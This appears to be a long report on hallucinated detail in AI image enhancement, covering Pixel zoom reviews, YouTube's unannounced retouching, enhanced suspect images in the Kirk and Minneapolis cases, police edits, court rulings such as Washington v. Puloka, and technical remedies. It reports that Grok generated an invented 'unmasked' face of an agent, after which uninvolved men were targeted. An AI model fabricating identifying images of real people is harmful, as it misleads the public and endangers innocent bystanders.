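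Jangid, Saha and colleagues at Samsung Research America reported in *F2IDiff* (December 2025) that generative models had been slow to reach flagship phones because of hallucinations. They gave two reasons why the usual research upscalers suit phones poorly. An ordinary phone picture is already good, so inventing a lot of detail improves it little. It is also at least 12 megapixels, while the upscalers handle about one megapixel at a time, so the software has to cut the picture into patches and caption each separately. A patch showing only part of a face or tree is hard to caption correctly. In one of their examples, the upscaler OSEDiff added a bird's tail to a picture with no bird in it.

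The first reason applies much less at 100x, where the input is poor. It is a better argument against using such models on everyday photographs than against Google's zoom. The Android Authority writer worries, though, that the practice will spread from 30x shots to 10x ones. The OnePlus 13 and OPPO's Find X8 series were already filling in missing detail at long range.

### Comparisons with a better lens

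Johnson, in *Here's how the Pixel's AI zoom compares to a real 100x lens*, photographed the same subjects around Seattle with a Pixel 10 Pro and a Nikon Coolpix P1100, a large camera whose lens reaches the equivalent of 3,000 millimetres. The Nikon also reduces noise and sharpens, but it starts from detail captured through its lens. Most reviewers make no such comparison and judge a zoomed picture by whether it looks right.

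| Subject | Approximate distance | The Pixel's enhanced picture at 100x |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | – | Recognisable, with a spongy texture |
| Stadium | 1 mile | Clean edges and readable numbers, but other writing went wrong and the metal cladding almost vanished |
| Starbucks headquarters | 2 miles | Some lamps turned into windows, and the tower clock looked melted |
| Space Needle | 3 miles | Distorted lines |
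| Parked aircraft | Fairly close | A clear improvement, despite heat haze |

The stadium and the Starbucks building are the most useful cases because the Nikon picture shows what was there. The Space Needle and the aircraft are harder to interpret because hot air bends light before it reaches either camera, and the Nikon did little better on the Space Needle. Johnson thought the aircraft showed the AI at its best and that AI might be the only remedy for heat haze. That may be so, but when haze has also spoiled the reference picture, an aircraft that looks clean may still be inaccurate.

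In Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos*, many of the moon's craters looked convincing in the Pixel's photos but did not entirely match the writer's own shot through a smart telescope.

Other tests had no such reference. In early samples published by Android Authority, a passenger jet at 100x had very thin wings and an engine that was not attached to the wing, errors that are obvious without a second camera's photo for comparison. A later, more favourable Android Authority article compared the Pixel with an iPhone 17 Pro at 20x and 40x. The Pixel kept the slight roughness of a ship's painted hull and the texture of its ropes, while the iPhone smoothed the paint. The Pixel's lettering was also sharper. The generative model does not run at 20x, so ordinary merging and sharpening explain part of the Pixel's advantage. The iPhone's smoothing is also an error, but it removes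 detail rather than adding it.

The 2026 phones have not changed the pattern much. Tom's Guide's *I put the Galaxy S26 Ultra vs. Pixel 10 Pro XL* preferred the Pixel's sparrow at 100x to Samsung's painterly one, but found that some of the Pixel's results looked "completely made up". Google's Pixel 11 Pro, released in August, extends the range to 120x. Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away* describes the model as rebuilding the distant image "with new, detail-rich pixels". PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) found the results usable, at least for social media. The phone still did not alter people, but it turned writing into nonsense shapes when the letters were too small to make out.

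Bhutani (2026), in *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, used the phone for a week in Delhi and checked one result in person. From across a park, the phone made the metal lettering on a stone building readable, but it also added a faint pattern to the window panes that was not there up close. The results were much worse in dim light, where the phone covered a can across a room and a distant road sign in gibberish.

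Like the laboratory studies, these tests mainly show that enhancement preserves large, well-lit structures but not small text. Google's safeguard for people has no equivalent for text. A phone could leave illegible words blurred, as it does faces, so that the owner would know not to rely on them.

### How much a review can establish

None of these reviews gives a failure rate. Johnson published examples of five subjects and Bhutani a handful, and neither counted successes and failures over a planned set of pictures. Reviewers have reason to show failures, such as a jet with a loose engine, because they are more interesting than a fence rendered correctly. Google has reason to show successes, such as the egret and deer on its own page. These examples show that both outcomes happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

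Before generative zoom reached phones, *Deep Burst Super-Resolution* (2021) collected 200 bursts of 14 raw frames each with a hand-held Samsung Galaxy S8, and photographed every scene with a Canon camera on a tripod at about four times the resolution. A similar collection at 30x to 120x, with legible signs at known distances, would properly test generative zoom. It would require a long lens and still air, but no cooperation from the phone's maker.

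The results would soon go out of date because Google can change the software through an app update, and outsiders can't inspect it. Reynolds told Johnson that engineers routinely remove artifacts in later updates, so the jet from August 2025 might come out differently today. The phone's model alone therefore doesn't fully identify what a reviewer tested.

Results from one phone do not carry over to another. *UniTele* (2026) notes that different phones, lenses, zoom levels and processing software can give the same scene different tones, blur, sharpening and leftover texture. A generative model that works well on one phone's telephoto pictures may treat another's sharpening marks as real detail.

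The Pixel saves the unprocessed picture next to the enhanced one, which helps testers because anyone can blur the enhanced version and see whether it matches the unprocessed one. The tester would have to estimate the blur, but the comparison would catch intrinsic hallucinations, such as an engine in the wrong place. It would miss an invented pattern in the window panes that was too fine for the sensor to record.

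### Enhancement that nobody requested

In 2025 YouTube altered videos whose creators had not requested any changes. Viewers began noticing odd faces and hair in Shorts, the site's short vertical videos, as early as June, according to Tubefilter (2025). Complaints grew in August, when the musician Rhett Shull published a video about the changes. Rick Beato, a music educator with more than 5 million subscribers, thought his hair looked strange and that he almost seemed to be wearing makeup, as quoted in Ynetnews' *YouTube secretly tests AI video retouching without creators’ consent*.

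The changes were small. PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025), drawing on a BBC report, lists sharper creases in clothes, smoother or more textured skin, and ears that sometimes warped. Shull's main evidence was that the same video looked different on YouTube and on Instagram. This comparison is reasonable but imperfect, because each site compresses uploads. The file Shull uploaded would be a better reference, and creators are among the few people in this field who normally still have the original.

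YouTube confirmed the processing through Rene Ritchie, its creator liaison. RouteNote's *YouTube has been quietly editing creators’ videos with AI* reports that Ritchie described it as a test on a limited number of Shorts and wrote "No GenAI, no upscaling". The aim was to "unblur, denoise and improve clarity". The denial does not rule out false or lost detail, because networks that are not generative can also hallucinate, and any denoiser that mistakes pores for noise will smooth a face. Koskie (2025), in *YouTube’s AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*, objects that neither the creators nor their viewers knew about the processing, which no choice of algorithm would fix.

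Complaints of this kind have spread to other services. In August 2026, Foley reported in *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon, unwanted AI images* that users of all three platforms were objecting to photos the companies had generated or edited without consent. Generating a new picture is different from retouching an existing one, and complaints alone can't establish how much the software changed. But even light retouching of a face could mislead people on a dating site.

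In early 2025, viewers reported similar problems in the Netflix version of *A Different World*, an American sitcom first broadcast between 1987 and 1993. They shared images in which faces were warped and the lettering on posters had become meaningless marks, and they blamed AI upscaling. Upscalers produce the same faults in experiments with small faces and text. An old recording of the broadcast is enough to confirm that a face was warped, but it can't show the original wording of a poster that was never legible in the broadcast.

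### What a provenance label records

Google's Pixel 10 attaches Content Credentials to every photograph it takes to disclose how the photo was made. The credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The camera software writes a record of how it made the file, adds a digital fingerprint computed from the image, and signs both with a cryptographic key. If someone later changes the picture or the record, the fingerprint or the signature no longer matches, and software that reads the credentials can detect this.

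The record for a generative zoom picture includes the phrase "edited with AI tools", as Johnson explains in the article on the Pixel 10 launch. Other photographs also have a record, showing that they came from a camera and whether the phone merged several frames, as for a panorama. Reynolds's reason for labelling everything is the "implied truth effect", meaning that if only AI pictures carried labels, people would assume every unlabelled picture was real.

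The credentials are easy to lose because a screenshot copies the pixels without them. A missing label therefore means only that the picture's history is unknown.

Even an intact label records only that a generative model worked on the file, not which parts it changed, how much it added or whether the additions are right. A photo of a sparrow with accurate feathers and a photo of a jet with a detached engine would carry the same label. The label also depends on which steps the maker counts as AI, and a conventional network that smooths skin might not count.

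A label identifying AI processing also helps only if people look at it. After a partial lunar eclipse in August 2026, Pixel 11 Pro owners posted very crisp pictures of the moon and praised the camera. Many of them had not realised that generative AI had rebuilt the pictures, according to Kellen (2026), in *Pixel 11 Pro Owners Are Roasting Its AI Pro Zoom Feature*, and other users mocked them for days. One owner made the processing obvious by posting a pair of pictures from a Pixel 10 Pro, one before enhancement and one after. A viewer can learn far more from the unprocessed picture than from the label, but that picture stays on the phone unless the owner shares it.

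## Case reports: enhanced images in manhunts, police work and courts

People use AI tools to enhance pictures of suspects and shootings, where a false detail can point to the wrong person. Most of the evidence comes from reporters and fact-checkers who noticed that a picture looked wrong, found the original and listed the differences. Their reports show that harm can occur but not how often, because nobody counts the accurate enhancements or the false ones that went unnoticed.

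### The search for Charlie Kirk's killer

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a right-wing activist, at Utah Valley University. The FBI published six security-camera stills of a "person of interest". Only one showed the man's face from the front, and he was wearing a cap and sunglasses, according to *Fact check* (2025) by the German broadcaster DW.

Several users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to enhance the stills. According to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*, Grok produced pictures of what looked like a different person. The sunglasses had changed shape, and the flag and apparent eagle on the shirt had become a white patch of random shapes. DW also found a watch that was not in the original, meaningless marks on the cap and an extra person in the background. One enhanced picture showed a man who looked much older than the 22-year-old suspect,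 according to CBS News. Another request for better quality produced a lookalike of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela.

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, posted one of Grok's pictures on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect". People shared the post more than 1,000 times, according to FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*. The office later added a note that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced, but left the post up, explaining that government agencies are discouraged from deleting posts. Some other altered pictures looked like FOX 13's own work because they carried its watermark, which the AI tool had presumably copied from a genuine picture.

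Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, told FOX 13 News that such pictures hamper an investigation by making people look for the wrong person. He also thought some people might not call the police if the suspect they had in mind didn't match the picture. Both effects are plausible, but the news reports don't identify any tip that was lost, and the police had the suspect in custody by 12 September.

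The clearest harm came after the arrest. When the authorities released the suspect's mugshot, people on TikTok and X compared it with Grok's picture and saw a different mouth, chin and nose. Some concluded that the police had the wrong man, even though the mugshot was the best available evidence of what the suspect looked like. Anyone could have found the false watch by looking at the FBI's still, but the invented face was harder to disprove that way because the cap and sunglasses hid much of the real one.

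### Two shootings in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026 a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that users of X asked Grok to "unmask" the agent, and that it apparently generated the realistic face that soon circulated. This request went beyond enhancement, because the eyewitness videos contained no information about the part of the face behind the mask. Hany Farid, who analyses digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told Brumfiel that ordinary enhancement also tends to invent facial details, so a clear result may be useless for identification.

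The face circulated with a name. At least two uninvolved men with that name became targets of public anger. One owned a gun shop in Missouri, and the other was the publisher of a Minnesota newspaper. Journalists later identified the agent as someone else.

It is uncertain how much the picture contributed to the false accusations. CP24's *Here's how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* cites NPR as reporting that the picture contributed to the false identification. But Brumfiel's report for NPR says that the picture and the name circulated together and that the origin of the name was unclear. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* says that people appeared to be running the invented faces through facial recognition and getting false matches. That could easily happen, because face-search software looks for the stored faces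 most similar to the one it receives, and even an invented face resembles some real people more than others. But Gizmodo also suggests that the name may have come from the newspaper publisher, in which case the invented face may not have contributed to the false identification.

On 24 January federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti in the same city. Someone used an AI tool, which the fact-checkers did not identify, to enhance a dark, extremely blurry frame from about a minute into an eyewitness video. In the enhanced version, a kneeling agent has no head and no hands, according to Thompson, in *Fact Check*. Another agent's hand is where the head should be, and it is sharp enough to show a wedding ring. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) adds that a boot has turned into something like rock or ice and a leg has merged with a gun on the ground.

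People, including a former Sky News presenter, shared the picture thousands of times despite the obvious error of a missing head. Some viewers thought it showed a gun in Pretti's hand. This was a serious mistake because officials disagreed about whether he was holding one when agents shot him. The homeland security secretary reportedly said that agents shot Pretti for brandishing a gun, while local authorities said the agents had already taken it. Thompson reports that, according to a frame-by-frame review of the original videos, an agent had disarmed Pretti before the moment in the picture. It isn't clear whether the AI tool drew something like a gun or viewers misread a confused image.

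Other people tried to match blurry footage to the government's photograph of Pretti's gun. Giancarlo Fiorella, of the investigative group Bellingcat, told CP24's sister channel that AI tools produced a sharp, detailed image of a weapon that didn't match the real one.

### A "sharpened" campaign photo

In November 2026 a reporter for *The Free Press*, an American news site, photographed a woman's shoes and bag at an election-night event for Abdul El-Sayed, who won a US Senate seat in Michigan. The reporter put the photo through ChatGPT and posted the result on X with a list of designer goods seen at the event. *Vanity Fair* pointed out that the bag and shoes seemed to have details that the real designs lack, according to The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT*. The reporter replied that ChatGPT had only brightened and sharpened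 the image, that the woman was wearing Valentino shoes and carrying a Chanel bag, and that "the observation holds."

The claim about brands may well be true, since the reporter was there. The picture might also meet a definition of semantic fidelity that requires only that the same objects be present. But the photo was supposed to support the claim, and people recognise a designer bag by small details such as the clasp and the stitching. If those are wrong, a careful viewer could reasonably conclude that the bag is counterfeit. Ordinary brightness and contrast controls would have avoided the problem because they don't redraw objects.

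Wrong details on a bag don't show that ChatGPT invented the woman, so The A.V. Club overstates in the other direction when it writes that the picture was not of a real person from Michigan.

### Police photographs

In January 2026 the police in League City, Texas, announced the arrest of a woman on a charge of organised retail theft. Detention officers had taken a blurry mugshot, and nobody checked it before it went into the system. Another officer enhanced it with AI in Canva, a design program, and the department sent the result to the press and posted it on Facebook. Shay (2026) reports in *League City police to review policies* that a sergeant said the aim was to make the photo clearer without changing how the woman looked.

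Nobody seems to have measured whether Canva changed the woman's face. The original was blurry, so even a careful comparison could miss a false detail. Unlike the people enhancing the FBI's stills, the police could presumably have taken another photograph while the woman was in custody, which would have been much better than enhancing the blurry one. The department had no rules on AI. It said it would review its practices and retrain jail staff to take clear pictures, which would remove most of the need for enhancement.

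In June 2025 a police officer in Westbrook, Maine, photographed drugs and equipment seized from a home. The officer then asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge, according to Womack, in *Maine PD apologizes after posting AI-edited drug bust photos on social media*. ChatGPT added the badge but also altered the packaging and other parts of the picture. Latin Times' *Maine Police Insist AI Photo of Drugs Seized in Bust* reports that when viewers noticed gibberish on the packets, the department insisted that the photo was real and the packaging was simply weird. Two days after posting the altered picture, the department admitted the alteration and published the original, according to KEYT.

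In its apology, quoted in Police Magazine's *Maine Agency Apologizes for Using AI to Edit Evidence Photo*, the department said nobody had realised adding a logo would alter anything else. The mistake is easy to make because pasting a logo in older software leaves every other pixel unchanged. A general AI image editor may redraw the whole picture, and telling it to preserve the rest of the image reduces unwanted changes but doesn't reliably prevent them. The officers' confidence in the altered photo is more worrying than the edit itself. The department had seized the packets and still had the original picture, yet it publicly vouched for the false version before checking.

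### The dispute over zooming in the Rittenhouse trial

At Kyle Rittenhouse's murder trial in Kenosha, Wisconsin, in November 2021, prosecutors wanted to zoom in on a drone video using an iPad. The defence objected that Apple's software used artificial intelligence to add things that were not in the recording. The judge told the prosecutors to show that it didn't. They had no expert ready, so the jury watched the video on a large television without the zoom. The judge later admitted enlarged images that a state crime laboratory analyst had prepared with forensic software. The jury acquitted Rittenhouse.

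The defence was right that enlarging a picture adds pixels. Choosing their values is called interpolation. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), an American body that writes guidance for forensic examiners, describes three common methods in *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022). Suppose a row of pixels with brightnesses 50, 50, 50, 150, 150, 150 crosses an edge, and the software inserts one new pixel between each neighbouring pair.

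- **Nearest neighbour** copies an adjacent pixel, so every new value is 50 or 150. The edge stays hard, but curves look jagged.
- **Bilinear** averages the adjacent pixels, so the new pixel at the edge is 100 and the edge looks softer.
- **Bicubic** uses two pixels on each side, with weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 in a common version. The new pixel at the edge is again 100, but the new one before it is about 44 and the new one after it is about 156.

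Bicubic interpolation can therefore produce a pixel darker or lighter than any of its neighbours, which appears as a faint halo. This is an error, but an examiner can calculate it exactly from the recorded pixels and the formula. The formula has no prior learned from other pictures, so it can't use what is common in them to add a watch or a face.

The large television did not avoid interpolation either. SWGDE notes that screens often resize a picture automatically and without notice when its dimensions differ from their own. Forensic Focus' *Image Enhancement Is an Essential Part of Forensic Video Analysis* points out that any display whose resolution differs from the image's has to estimate new pixel values. SWGDE recommends preparing exhibits in advance at a known magnification and bringing both the original and the enlarged version to court.

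SWGDE suggests that nearest neighbour may be safer for enlarging a small object, such as a weapon in someone's hands, because the visible blocks show how few pixels the camera recorded. A smoother method may give a better idea of the shape of a larger object. Enlarging an image tenfold in each direction turns each recorded pixel into 100, so one wrong value can affect a large area of the exhibit.

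### *Washington v. Puloka*

A Washington state court considered a much stronger kind of enhancement in 2024. The defendant faced three murder charges over a 2021 shooting outside a bar and claimed self-defence. A bystander had recorded about ten seconds of it on a phone, but the footage was blurry and low-resolution. The defence hired a videographer, who enhanced the footage first with Topaz Video AI, which uses machine learning to enlarge and sharpen video, and then with Adobe Premiere Pro. Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* gives the fullest account.

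The videographer, who had no forensic training, could not say under cross-examination what videos Topaz had used to train the program or whether it used generative AI, and agreed that the algorithm was opaque and proprietary. The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst, who testified that the enhanced video had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, Fredericks also said that the program had added and removed information and altered shapes and colours.

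The defence called such criticism exaggerated and described the enhanced video as a "faithful depiction of the original", according to NBC News Clone's *Washington state judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video as evidence*, an adapted copy of a 2024 NBC News report. Topaz Labs, however, told reporters that it strongly recommends against using its AI for forensic or legal purposes.

The judge excluded the enhanced video on 29 March 2024, on three grounds:

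1. **General acceptance.** Washington uses the *Frye* test, from a 1923 ruling, which requires the relevant scientific community to accept a new technique. The judge decided that this community was forensic video analysts, not video producers, and that they had neither reviewed nor accepted the program and could not reproduce its results.
2. **Reliability.** The state's rule on expert testimony requires evidence that is reliable and helps the jury. The defence offered no validation tests.
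3. **Risk of confusion.** Any value the video had as evidence was outweighed by the danger of misleading the jury and of a long "trial within a trial" about the AI model.

The choice of community largely decided the first point, because film studios and other video producers do use Topaz's software. The judge's choice makes sense, since a jury deciding whether someone fired in self-defence needs to know whether a hand was really where the picture shows it, whereas a film-maker can accept a program because the result looks good.

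Some of the arguments against the video are weaker than the ruling. The number of pixels is of very little use to a court, since bicubic enlargement by four in each direction also produces 16 times as many pixels. The important difference is that Topaz's pixel values depend on a learned prior. Resch suggests asking experts about Cohen and colleagues' theorem, and presents it as proof that more realistic restorations are necessarily more uncertain. But the theorem describes averages and doesn't show how much detail a particular program invented in a particular video.

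The court heard that the program had changed the footage, but the published accounts of the case don't identify any hand or weapon that it drew incorrectly. They don't mention an error rate for similar footage either. An expert could estimate one by filming staged scenes with a good camera and a poor phone, enhancing the phone footage and counting the false details.

Both sides used the original video at trial. The jury convicted the defendant in May 2024, and the sentence was life without parole. Nobody can tell from the outcome whether the enhanced version would have changed the verdict.

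### Rules and guidance since the ruling

*Puloka* is a trial-court ruling, so it doesn't bind other courts. As of December 2025, Resch knew of no published US decision that had approved generative enhancement as trial evidence. *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but expected courts to accept similar technology eventually.

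Federal courts and most states now follow *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, instead of *Frye*. A judge may consider whether the technique has been tested and peer reviewed, its known error rate, the standards that control its use and its acceptance among scientists. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025) stresses that these factors are guidelines, not requirements. *Daubert* is therefore more flexible than *Frye*, and a thoroughly tested AI program might pass before most examiners had accepted it.

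Courts have long admitted conventionally enhanced images. In *United States v. Fisher* (2022), a federal court in Montana treated enhanced stills as duplicates of the original because they reproduced it accurately. Resch argues that generative output can't qualify as a duplicate because it contains detail the camera never recorded. On this view, whoever offers the picture would have to defend the method, even if the original video is also in evidence. A proposed federal Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, would similarly apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert.

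Forensic guidance lags behind the software. SWGDE defines enhancement as any deliberate alteration intended to improve the look of an image, which covers both adjusting contrast and inventing a face. The three rulings it lists on enhancement do not include *Puloka*. Its 2022 guidance on resizing advises caution with machine-learning methods, because an examiner may struggle to identify what the software did and repeat it. In summer 2026, no title on SWGDE's *Current Documents* page was devoted to AI enhancement, though documents with more general titles may discuss it. The overview of AI in video analysis listed there dated from January 2021.

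Examiners should record their work in enough detail for a similarly trained person to repeat it, according to SWGDE's *Guidelines for Forensic Image Analysis* (2024), a draft that became final in March 2025. This rule is sensible, but following it doesn't prove that an enhanced image is accurate. An examiner who saved the model, the settings and the random starting noise could probably reproduce a diffusion upscaler's output almost perfectly, including its false details. Even that may be impossible with an online chatbot, because the company can change the model at any time.

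Guidance for judges also covers openly enhanced evidence. The National Center for State Courts' *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence* distinguishes cases in which the parties acknowledge the use of AI. Disclosure is important because enhancement can affect a case without reaching a jury. For example, the police might use an enhanced picture to justify a search warrant. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* advises defence lawyers to find out whether an officer relied on generative enhancement to "see" something that was not in the original.

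### Enhancement as a source of leads

Investigators have good reason to enhance pictures. The *Standard Guide for Forensic Digital Image Processing* says that processed images can yield information that is not readily apparent in the original, which can help an expert reach a conclusion they might otherwise miss. The guide covers image processing in general. The forensic analyst George Reis told NBC News about a handful of cases in which investigators had used AI to clarify number plates, but he thought it was premature to use AI in casework without more research.

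Number plates suit controlled tests because the correct characters are known. For *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 sequences of real plates, each with five low-resolution and five high-resolution images. They enlarged the low-resolution images with networks designed for plates, then had a program read the results.

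| Input to the reading program | Plates read correctly | Plates read wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| One low-resolution image | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| One upscaled image | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Five upscaled images, combined by a vote on each character | 44.7% | 55.3% |

Upscaling helped a lot, but even the best method got more than half of the plates wrong. If every wrong reading belonged to a real car, anyone who treated the output as proof would accuse the wrong driver more often than the right one. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of upscaling, because a reading program trained on low-resolution plates might have done better without it.

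A wrong reading of a plate can still be useful, because a single wrong character is enough to make the whole reading count as wrong. If each of seven characters had the same independent chance of being right, a success rate of 44.7 per cent for whole plates would correspond to about 89 per cent for single characters. Readings would then average fewer than one wrong character, so investigators could search for plates that differ from a reading in one or two places.

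Investigators would then need independent evidence to choose among the candidates. Suppose that a fifth of all possible plate numbers are in use, and that one car in 100 matches the model and colour in the video. A random wrong number would have a one in 500 chance of belonging to a matching car. With ten wrong candidates, the chance that at least one belongs to a matching car is about 2 per cent. If investigators check 500 candidates, they should expect to find about one innocent driver with a matching car, so a match alone is not enough to accuse anyone.

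The same approach is much riskier with faces. A registry can show that a number doesn't exist or belongs to the wrong kind of car, but no comparable check exists for an invented chin. Publishing the picture increases the risk, because thousands of people may compare it with everyone they know, and some will find a resemblance.

Bueermann rejected the comparison people sometimes make between enhanced pictures and police sketches, which can also be wrong and still produce leads. A sketch is based on a witness's memory of the person, whereas the extra detail in an enhanced face may come entirely from pictures of other people. A sketch also looks like a drawing, so viewers know that someone interpreted the witness's memory.

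In KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, suggested a more limited courtroom use for AI video, as a visual aid like a reconstruction of how an accident might have happened. This could work for showing jurors one side's theory, if they also see the original. But a reconstruction usually looks artificial, while an enhanced video looks like a better recording of the event, so jurors could easily forget which parts the camera captured.

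## Trials of remedies: constraining, retraining and flagging

Developers have tried to reduce invented detail by constraining an upscaler's output and retraining the upscaler on a fidelity score. Another approach marks the parts of the output that may be wrong without changing them. Most of these methods need access to the model, so they are of little use to someone who can only add a fidelity instruction to a prompt.

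### Correcting the output to match the input

The simplest constraint is a correction after upscaling. The software shrinks the output, subtracts the result from the input, and adds the difference back to the output:

corrected output = output + A⁺(y − A(output))

A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the forward model A. If A averages two-by-two blocks, A⁺ copies each value into all four pixels of its block.

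The striped block 200, 0, 200, 0 shrinks to 100. If an upscaler returns 230, 30, 230, 30, the average is 130, so the software subtracts 30 from every pixel and recovers the original exactly. If the upscaler instead returns 30, 230, 30, 230, the stripes are in the wrong place as well as too bright. The same subtraction gives 0, 200, 0, 200, which also shrinks to 100 and so matches the input exactly, although every pixel is wrong by 200. The correction removes the intrinsic error but leaves the extrinsic one, and the mean squared error falls only from 40,900 to 40,000.

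Without noise, this correction never increases the squared error, but it can fix only a limited amount, because when a picture is enlarged eight times in each direction, the input has only one number for every 64 in the output.

*GAN Prior based Null-Space Learning for Consistent Super-Resolution* (2022) adds a step of this kind to a GAN called Panini. The remaining mismatches came from saving the picture, which cuts off values outside the permitted range. Noise is a bigger problem in practice. If noise has raised the input pixel from 100 to 110, the correction forces the block to average 110, even when the upscaler had correctly produced an average of 100. Like the consistency check, the correction requires a known forward model.

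Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2025), in *Trustworthy Image Super-Resolution via Generative Pseudoinverse*, built the constraint into the upscaler. They trained a reversible network that converts a picture into two sets of numbers, one for the small version and one for everything that shrinking erases. A diffusion model generates only the second set, and the network runs in reverse to combine it with the real input. Shrinking the output should therefore produce almost the same small image, whatever the diffusion model invents.

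The researchers tested this on faces enlarged from 16 by 16 pixels to 128 by 128. The table's last column converts the consistency error into a typical mismatch per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale, assuming they measured brightness from 0 to 1.

| Method | PSNR | Consistency error (× 10⁻⁵) | Typical mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 16.88 | 161.1 | 10 |
| IDM, the most consistent earlier method | 24.01 | 2.14 | 1.2 |
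| New method, 7 diffusion steps | 24.09 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| New method, 100 diffusion steps | 23.16 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

The new method cut the consistency error by a factor of 7 to 36, but IDM was already within about one brightness level of the input, so there was very little intrinsic error to remove. The simple correction above could also have brought IDM's error close to zero, because this kind of shrinking is linear, though adding the same amount across a block can leave visible seams. With 100 steps, the new method was more consistent than with 7 but less accurate by PSNR. The study's three scores (PSNR, SSIM and consistency) don't measure whether the output still looked like the same person.

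Floros and colleagues describe consistency as necessary for a trustworthy restoration, but say that looser agreement with the input may be better for some uses. They recommend their method mainly where noise is negligible. *P-Flow* (2026) tests enlargement by 8 and 16 times and pictures with up to 99 per cent of their pixels missing. It notes that in these cases matching the data can't determine the missing semantic content, so the result depends heavily on the prior.

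### Keeping text guidance where it belongs

Some upscalers add false detail because words describing one part of a picture affect another part. *SRSR* describes a fix that requires no retraining:

1. A segmentation program tries to locate each tag in the blurred input. If it can't find a "tower", the software drops that tag.
2. At each position, the software sets the weight of any tag that belongs elsewhere to zero and scales up the rest. If "building", "water" and "tower" had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a position inside the building, "building" would now have all the weight, leaving aside punctuation and other markers.
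3. Where no tag applies, the software uses the prediction made without text.

Finding the regions takes about 0.12 seconds for a small input. On the RealSR photographs, the full method raised SeeSR's PSNR from 25.18 to 26.40 and improved LPIPS from 0.301 to 0.272, but MUSIQ fell from 69.8 to 62.9. The researchers argue that no-reference metrics such as MUSIQ give higher scores to hallucinated detail, and their examples support this, but a plainer or blurrier picture would also score lower.

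Step 2 adds little once step 3 is in place. Removing step 2 lowered the average PSNR by only 0.001 decibels and made LPIPS slightly worse. Making the segmentation program stricter, so that it dropped more tags, raised PSNR further, to 26.60. Comparing the method with SeeSR running without text guidance anywhere would therefore help show how much the segmentation contributes. OSEDiff, a one-step upscaler, doesn't use this kind of guidance, so only the first two steps apply to it. Its PSNR rose by just 0.10.

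### A more cautious sampling step

Diffusion restorers often alternate between a small step that uses the prior to make the picture more realistic and another that brings it closer to the input. Jin and colleagues argue that hallucinations can enter during the first step and remain after the second, because the input contains too little information to rule them out. In one of their examples, a widely used method called DPS restored a blurred face but added part of a pair of glasses that the person wasn't wearing.

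Their method, Robust Prior Update (RPU), changes only the first move. The software shifts the current picture slightly in the direction opposite to the prior's push and calculates the prior's next move from there. It then applies that move to the unshifted picture. Suppose a pixel is at 100 and the prior would raise it by 8. The software might shift the pixel to 98, where the prior would raise it by 6, and so move the original pixel to 106 instead of 108. The aim is to avoid large changes that depend on the picture's exact current values.

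The researchers compared RPU with DPS on 1,000 pictures for each task and showed readers both outputs beside the original. The table shows the number of pictures for which a majority of readers judged one method's output more faithful.

| Pictures and damage | RPU preferred | DPS preferred | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, a quarter of the picture missing | 102 | 10 | 888 |
| Faces, Gaussian blur | 25 | 4 | 971 |
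| Faces, motion blur | 23 | 5 | 972 |
| Varied subjects, a quarter missing | 20 | 16 | 964 |
| Varied subjects, Gaussian blur | 8 | 3 | 989 |
| Varied subjects, motion blur | 5 | 6 | 989 |

For faces with a missing square, readers had no majority preference on nearly nine pictures in ten. On the rest, the majority preferred RPU 91 per cent of the time, which is far more than chance would produce. The paper's abstract features the 91 per cent figure. On varied subjects, none of the differences was statistically significant.

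RPU raised PSNR by 0.68 decibels for the missing square and by about 0.1 for the blurred faces. In every task, it also worsened FID, which measures how closely a set of outputs resembles a set of real images. The researchers say that RPU's faces can look slightly smoother. This suggests that RPU partly moves along Blau and Michaeli's curve, giving up some realism for accuracy, and SRSR's lower MUSIQ score could have a similar cause. A fairer test would first adjust the older method until its outputs were equally smooth, then compare how much detail each method invented.

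### Retraining on a fidelity score

Measures of hallucination can also serve as rewards in training. The reward in *Hallucination Score* compares the output with the original using features from the vision network DINO, plus a smaller term based on MUSIQ. The method couldn't use GPT-4o's ratings directly because they are slow and expensive to obtain and hard to optimise through. The training program calculates how each weight in the upscaler affected the reward and adjusts a small set of added weights to increase it. Training took only 200 rounds of 32 images.

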